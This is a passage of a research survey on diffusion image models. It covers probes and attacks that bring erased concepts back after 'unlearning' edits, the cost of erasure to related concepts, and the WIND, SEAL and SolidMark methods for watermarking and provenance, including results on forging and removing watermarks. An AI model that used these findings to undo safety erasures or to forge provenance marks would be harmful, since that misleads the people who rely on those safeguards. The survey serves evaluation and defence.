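One kind of probe searches for an input that still produces the concept. Textual inversion was the strongest test in the preprint, but its results can differ from those of other searches. It succeeded against RECE 58.2% of the time, while UnlearnDiffAtk, which looks for adversarial prompts, succeeded only 7.2% of the time. Using UnlearnDiffAtk alone would have made RECE seem much safer than it was.

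Another kind of test supplies visual context. In inpainting, the erased model fills in the masked centre of a picture of the concept. The task vector edit resists textual inversion, but the edited model still completed a recognisable *Starry Night*. The accuracy scores are much less informative, because the classifier is given the whole picture and the mask covers only about a fifth of it. A church with a blurred middle, for example, may still be classified as a church. Accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 69.1% for the seven erased models and was 77.7% for the original. Lu and colleagues restricted their CLIP scores to the masked area to avoid inflating them, and STEREO scored 22.7, compared with 29.5 for the original model.

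A partly denoised image can also provide visual context. In this test, the original model carries out the first few denoising steps and the erased model does the rest. With STEREO, the classifier recognised the concept in 3.2% of images when the original model did 5 of the 50 steps, and in 21.2% when it did 10. Part of that increase may come from the original model, because a partly denoised image already contains some of the concept. But with 10 steps by the original model, the rate was 62.1% for UCE and 3.2% for gradient ascent. The starting images alone can't explain a gap that large, so the comparison between methods is more informative than any single percentage.

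A simpler test adds extra noise at every step, so that the generation process explores more widely than usual. It requires neither a prompt search nor a picture of the concept. ESD-x produced the erased object in 30.7% of cases and UCE in 21.9%, compared with 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. These percentages are based on the best of 24 attempts, chosen by CLIP score, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user would see the concept.

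A comparison in the preprint's appendix suggests that the extra noise matters less than it first seems. Standard samplers that add a normal amount of randomness already brought the object back in about 17% to 18% of images under UCE and 20% to 21% under ESD-x. This is arguably more worrying, since it takes no special technique. The preprint's proof sketch for this probe adds little because it assumes that traces of the concept remain.

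The last kind of probe tracks how the outputs change as the erasure gets stronger. Gradient ascent and the task vector edit moved the images steadily towards one consistent replacement, while the two ESD variants changed them more abruptly and produced varied replacements. This matches the predictions, but the researchers acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent replacement too.

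The final version adds a probe in which a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in partly denoised images, steers each denoising step towards the concept. According to the project page by Lu and colleagues, this probe revealed traces of the concept even in models that had withstood other probes. The earlier objection applies here too, because the classifier learned the concept from examples, so some of the traces may come from the classifier rather than the model.

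Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence for this is good for UCE and the two ESD variants, where concepts returned without any search. Showing that gradient ascent or STEREO removed anything is much harder, since the evidence is largely that probes failed. They also accept that some methods don't fit neatly into either category. The task vector edit and STEREO looked like removal under adversarial search but less so when given visual context, and future methods may need a category of their own.

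The range of concepts is also narrow, with no actions, relationships or abstract ideas such as violence. There is no agreed ideal to measure erasure against. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also erase Edvard Munch's, and whether the answer should be the same if Munch's style were erased instead. Losing both styles might count as thorough erasure or as serious damage to the model, depending on what the person who requested the erasure wanted.

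### Looking inside the erased model

Later work has adopted the distinction more than tested it. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) cite it in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* and examine what changes inside the model. They compare internal activity for prompts that differ only in the concept, such as a cat and a dog in the same scene. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. This helps them find features that responded to cats before the erasure and respond less afterwards. They then push the erased model's activity along those features while it generates an image, without changing its weights or the prompt.

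Under UCE, this brought cats back in 76% of test images, while equally large pushes along random features brought back none. Nudity returned in 48% to 77% of images across five methods. Artistic styles mostly did not return, with no recovery of Monet's under any of the six methods and at most 15% for Van Gogh's. For each case, the main results use whichever of two ways of choosing where to intervene did better on the test images themselves, so the recovery rates are somewhat optimistic. Shi and colleagues also warn that the pushes carry information from the original model, so the erased model might be building a cat from what it receives. The failure to recover Monet's style shows only that the interventions they tried don't work.

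Reading the weights directly would avoid that problem. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that supposedly erased knowledge remained detectable in a network's weights and resurfaced after further training, even on unrelated data. The network also tended to return to its original way of encoding that knowledge. It is not yet known whether reading the weights works on the larger models people use.

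*Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) sorts erasure methods into three groups by how they intervene. It puts ESD in the "guidance-based" group and UCE in another, while Lu and colleagues classify both as avoidance. The two schemes are compatible, since one describes the technique and the other its effect on what the model can still generate.

### The cost to neighbouring concepts

The "unrelated" concepts in the table above were the other items on the list of thirteen. Testing a model on churches and golf balls after erasing parachutes reveals little about how well it still generates closely related concepts, such as hot-air balloons. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) lists damage to neighbouring concepts among the side effects that existing metrics miss.

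Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that some of this damage is unavoidable. Suppose that moving the model's internal activity by a distance $\delta$ changes the probability of drawing a horse by at most $K\delta$. To bring that probability from nearly 1 down to $\varepsilon$, an edit must then move the activity for horse prompts by at least about $(1-\varepsilon)/K$. If a share $\kappa$ of the region that horses occupy also belongs to other concepts, the edit moves those too, which leads to the bound

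$$\gamma\ \geq\ \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{K},$$

where $\gamma$ measures the average movement for the other concepts. With no overlap the bound is zero. With any overlap, erasing the horse perfectly while leaving everything else untouched is impossible.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's title. It sets a minimum for how far the activity must move, but not for how bad a donkey must look afterwards, and if $K$ is large, that minimum may be too small to matter. The theorem also depends on assumptions about how activity relates to images, which the authors checked empirically.

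Wang and colleagues compared thirteen erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found none that both kept the erased concept from returning and preserved related concepts well, including three designed to protect other concepts. They used indirect prompts, such as "a jockey at the racetrack", to see whether a horse would appear without being named. Across five erased concepts, the concept reappeared only 3.5% of the time with STEREO, but the method scored 18.0 out of 100 for preserving related concepts. SEOT, which intervenes during generation, scored 85.1 for preservation, but the erased concept reappeared 24.5% of the time.

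STEREO also did more damage when the erased concept overlapped more with its neighbours. Its preservation score was 32.0 for castles, which share an estimated 27% of their region with neighbours, and 1.8 for dogs, which share 89%. The damage from erasure therefore depends heavily on the concept. Removing castles may also remove some palaces, while removing dogs with STEREO is likely to remove puppies and labradors too.

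### Do newer methods get a better deal?

Several 2026 papers report methods with a better balance, usually achieved by giving up some robustness. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, point out that some earlier methods remove everything in the target's direction, including visual structure the target shares with other concepts. Their method, CARE, adjusts that direction using a small set of concepts to keep, and one parameter controls the trade-off. They report better preservation with "competitive" erasure, so the gain is more in precision than in resistance to attack. *GRACE* (2026), which adapts the strength of its edit during generation, reports favourable trade-offs on several kinds of diffusion model.

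*Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) is more explicit about its trade-off: its method balances erasure and preservation well, but suppresses recovery through Concept Inversion less strongly than STEREO and DUO, another robust method, which both significantly degrade other images. Saha and colleagues likewise argue that STEREO erases too much because it focuses only on robustness. These findings are consistent with Wang's bound, because a method can improve on earlier ones without reaching the limit.

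*TEA* (2026) seems to come closest to combining robustness with image quality. It edits only the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, it had the lowest average attack success rate across three attacks that use adversarial prompts, and it gave better image quality than AdvUnlearn, a robust method that trains against such prompts. But TEA leaves the network that draws the images unchanged, so it is almost by construction what Lu and colleagues call avoidance. It could suit a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights could put the original text encoder back.

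## Can one tell where a generated image came from?

The owner of an image model can usually recognise images the model generated if nobody has altered them much. This is harder when someone has cropped an image heavily or is trying to deceive the owner. At NYU, Cohen worked on two watermarking methods, WIND and SEAL. With both, the owner puts a hidden signal into every image and can later detect it with a secret key.

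A watermark should not make images worse or less varied, and it should survive the compression, resizing and cropping that images go through online. It should also resist forgery, in which someone makes an image that the owner's model did not generate pass as watermarked by the owner. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Arabi, Feuer and colleagues (2024) argue that forgery is often more worrying than removal, because it can falsely link a company to illegal content.

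These aims conflict, because a detector that still detects its mark after heavy alteration will probably also detect it after someone has added offensive content to the picture. A stricter detector rejects more of these altered images, but also more genuine images that people have only cropped.

### WIND: recognising the noise itself

Both methods put the watermark in the initial noise from which the model generates an image. Tree-Ring, a 2023 method from another group, had already done this by adding a ring-shaped pattern to the frequencies of the noise. To check an image, the owner uses noise inversion to estimate the initial noise, then looks for the pattern. But the pattern makes the noise slightly less random, so the images as a group differ slightly from ordinary ones, which attackers can exploit. A successor, RingID, changed the patterns so that the owner could tell more keys apart.

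Arabi and colleagues realised that the noise needs no added pattern to be recognisable, because two random arrays of this size are almost never alike. Their method, WIND, appeared at ICLR in 2025. The owner keeps a long secret key $s$ and allows $N$ possible noises. For each new image, the program picks a number $i$ between 1 and $N$ at random and computes

$$\text{seed}=\text{hash}(i,s),\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,I)\ \text{generated from that seed}.$$

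The hash function scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse. The same $i$ and $s$ always give the same noise, so the owner can recreate any noise array without storing it. To speed up the later search, the program also sorts the noises into $M$ groups by the remainder when $i$ is divided by $M$, and adds a RingID pattern that marks the group. It then generates the image as usual.

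To check a suspect image, the owner uses noise inversion with the private model to estimate the image's initial noise. The owner then identifies the group from the pattern, recreates the noises in that group and compares each with the estimate. With 100,000 noises in 2,048 groups, this leaves only about 49 noises to compare.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrays that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The noise recovered from a genuine image had an average similarity of 0.888 to the true noise, even though the owner inverted the image without knowing the prompt. Unrelated noise averaged 0.000. The team made imitations by estimating a watermarked image's noise with a similar public model and generating a new image from the estimate, and these averaged 0.166. A threshold of 0.5 therefore separates genuine images from both, and the team estimates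 that unrelated noise has a less than $10^{-19}$ chance of passing it.

The hash also prevents someone who learns one noise, and even its number and seed, from working out the secret key or any other noise. But it doesn't stop them from reusing the noise they have. Protection against reuse depends on a private model being hard to invert accurately, which the team tested only against some attacks.

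### How much the search matters

The main test of WIND measured whether the detector could identify the right key after common edits. This is harder than detecting that a watermark is present, and Tree-Ring scored low because it can distinguish few keys.

| Method | Keys | Unedited | Cropped and rescaled | Average of seven conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 2,048 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 6.6% |
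| RingID | 2,048 | 100% | 8.0% | 81.9% |
| WIND, fast search | 100,000 | 100% | 6.0% | 81.4% |
| WIND, full search | 100,000 | 100% | 93.0% | 96.9% |

The fast search looks only in the group that the pattern indicates, while the full search goes on to the other groups if it finds no match there. The two rows for WIND use the same 2,048 groups, so the whole advantage over RingID comes from the full search. The group marker is a RingID pattern and shares RingID's weakness to cropping, so cropping sends the fast search to the wrong group. Using 128 larger groups raised the fast search to 47% on cropped images. Speed may not be a serious obstacle, since detection with 100,000 noises in 32 groups took 22 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 14 for RingID.

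However, the full search in these tests took the closest noise without setting a threshold. Its 96.9% shows that the right noise is usually the closest, but not that the owner can reliably tell a watermarked image from an unmarked one. This matters in another of the paper's experiments, which repeatedly passed images through a diffusion model that added noise and removed it again. After 40 rounds, the similarity had fallen to 0.170, yet the search still picked the right noise out of 10,000 every time. That similarity is practically the same as the imitations' 0.166, so a threshold low enough to accept these originals would accept many forgeries too. The threshold of 0.5 that stops the imitations would reject a typical original after only ten rounds, when the similarity was 0.493. WIND can resist removal or forgery very well, but these figures don't show it doing both at one setting.

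A single image made without the group marker is one the model could have produced without a watermark. With the marker, the distortion is similar to RingID's. The guarantee also weakens once the owner has made more than $N$ images and has to reuse noises, because the same noise and prompt give the same picture. A busy service would pass 100,000 images quickly, but Arabi and colleagues expect that faster search methods could handle tens of millions of noises.

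An attacker can also edit something harmful into a genuine image, which is easier than copying the noise and leaves most of the picture, and the watermark, unchanged. To counter this, the team proposes that the owner keep a record of past prompts and seeds to look up what the model was originally asked to draw.

### SEAL: tying the noise to the meaning

Arabi, Witter and colleagues designed *SEAL* (2025) to avoid such a record, which grows with every image and needs protecting. Their method, presented at the computer vision conference ICCV, makes the noise depend on what the picture shows.

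The program first generates a preview image from ordinary noise. A captioning model describes the preview, and a language model turns the caption into a vector $v$ that represents its meaning. The program then divides the initial noise into 1,024 patches. For each patch, it draws seven random directions and records whether $v$ points toward or away from each one, which gives seven bits. A hash of these bits, the patch's position and a secret key determines the noise in that patch. The model then generates the final image from this noise, so every picture released takes two generations.

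The detector captions the suspect image and calculates from that caption what the noise in each patch should have been. It also estimates the actual noise by inversion. If the two match in enough patches, it classifies the image as watermarked.

Suppose the vectors of the two captions are an angle $\theta$ apart. A random direction separates them with probability $\theta/180^\circ$, so each bit agrees with probability $1-\theta/180^\circ$. A patch matches only if all seven of its bits do, and the expected number of matches is

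$$1024\left(1-\frac{\theta}{180^\circ}\right)^{7}.$$

That gives about 105 patches at 50° and about 60 at 60°. With a threshold of 79, roughly the number expected at 55°, an image at 50° almost always passes and one at 60° rarely does.

This is why changing an image's meaning invalidates its watermark. If a forger reuses the noise from a picture of a beach in a picture of a riot, the noise is still genuine, but the detector now computes the expected noise from a caption about a riot. For two unrelated captions, at 90° to each other, only about eight patches should match by chance.

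The experiments used a much looser cut-off than this example. Arabi and colleagues required only 12 matches, which the formula predicts even at about 85°, where the captions have almost nothing in common. Errors in the inversion may eliminate some true matches and justify a lower threshold, but the detector they tested didn't have the sharp boundary at 55°.

They then pasted a cat onto watermarked images to test whether SEAL could detect the edit. WIND and Tree-Ring can't detect it because they don't check what an image shows. SEAL's basic detector scored a ROC-AUC of only 0.551, barely better than guessing. This is surprising, because in a similar experiment a pasted cat turned the caption's vector by 71° on average, which should have broken most of the matches.

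A second check, the spatial test, worked much better. Seven bits allow only 128 valid noises for each patch, so the owner can try them all. Patches that match none of them are suspect, and if they lie together, someone has probably edited that part of the picture. Adding this test raised the ROC-AUC to 0.982, and it was still 0.954 for objects at a tenth of the image's scale.

The team accepts that SEAL is easier to remove than some other watermarks. Its average ROC-AUC after common edits was 0.896. Similar prompts also produce partly identical noise, so a collection of related images may reveal information about the watermark. The owner can change the secret key periodically but must then try several keys to detect the watermark. A forger who stays close to the image's original meaning may still succeed. The team considers the damage limited in that case, though changing a small detail can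 ruin someone's reputation even if the caption stays almost the same.

### Tests by attackers and rivals

Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image*, a paper Cohen co-supervised, that noise-based watermarks, including WIND, could be forged or removed. Arabi and colleagues, who designed WIND, had written that they suspected a sufficiently capable attacker could still remove their watermark, but hoped that a more robust one would at least reduce the spread of false information.

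Two groups tested these watermarks in 2026 alongside their own methods. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried three kinds of forgery in *SLICE*, and WIND accepted every forged image. SEAL accepted 0% and 7% in two of the tests, so checking the meaning helps. It accepted 81% in the third, where the changes were local and the overall scene stayed coherent. Their alternative, SLICE, ties a picture's subject, action, setting and details to separate regions of the noise. It accepted 19% in the third test, but its detector failed almost completely after aggressive cropping and rescaling.

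*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) tested detection after edits instead. It allowed each detector a generous false-alarm rate of 20% on unmarked images. At that setting, SEAL's detector caught every unedited watermarked image and 97.9% of those that had been compressed or changed in appearance. It caught only 14.5% after crops and shifts, and 10.0% after small edits by an AI image editor. Both figures are below the false-alarm rate, so the detector had effectively lost the watermark.

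Some of those AI edits added a cat, a change that SEAL is designed to reject. But detection also fell, to 8.5%, when a picture was moved by eight pixels, which doesn't change its meaning. This is probably because SEAL compares the noise patch by patch, and a shift misaligns the patches. Arabi and colleagues had suggested adding a search over positions and rotations, as in WIND, and this might fix much of the problem.

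Yossef and colleagues also found that SEAL made images from the same prompt 13.2% less varied when the owner kept using one key. Tree-Ring caused no such loss. SEAL's loss of variety follows from its design, since similar captions lead to similar noise.

Both groups had an interest in making SEAL look weak, but their results fit the limits SEAL's designers described. The alternatives also have trade-offs. Yossef and colleagues' method generates up to 32 ordinary images and uses a secret key to choose which one to release, so it works even without access to the model's noise. Its strongest version detected 48.2% of cropped and shifted images at the 20% false-alarm rate. At a more realistic 1%, it detected only 13.5% of single unedited images, so it suits collections from one source better than individual pictures.

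### SolidMark: tracing a picture to the training data

A generated picture may also be a copy of a training image. Researchers usually check for this by generating many images and searching the training data for near-copies. Failing to find a particular photograph this way is only weak evidence that the model has not memorised it.

*SolidMark* (Kriplani, Pham and colleagues, 2025), which Cohen co-wrote, offers a way to score how strongly a model has memorised an individual image. Before training, the researchers add a grey border of random brightness to each image. After training, they give the model the image and its caption without the border and have it fill the border in. The brightness is unrelated to the picture, so a model that hasn't memorised the image can match it only by chance. The closer the model comes to the original grey, the stronger the evidence of memorisation.

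The team used SolidMark to re-examine four remedies that act against copying when the model generates an image. The remedies had reduced copying by 3.6% to 16.3% on the usual measure of similarity, but SolidMark showed no significant reduction, with changes ranging from a 6.6% fall to a 5.5% rise. The team suggests this is because the remedies disrupt the cues in a prompt, while SolidMark also gives the model most of the picture.

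However, the test may have had little room to show an improvement. In a related experiment on a model fine-tuned with 5,000 bordered images, 1,085 guesses came within 0.1 of the right brightness. If the team scored all 5,000 images on a scale from 0 to 1, about 1,000 guesses would be that close by luck. At the strictest tolerance, 0.005, 68 guesses matched, compared with about 50 expected by luck. Remedies can't reduce lucky guesses, so the lack of a clear effect is weak evidence that the remedies fail.

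SolidMark also works only for images that had the border during training, so it cannot be used to check most existing models. Kriplani and colleagues recommend using it with other measures, partly because heavily duplicated images receive a different border each time and the model may not learn any one of them.
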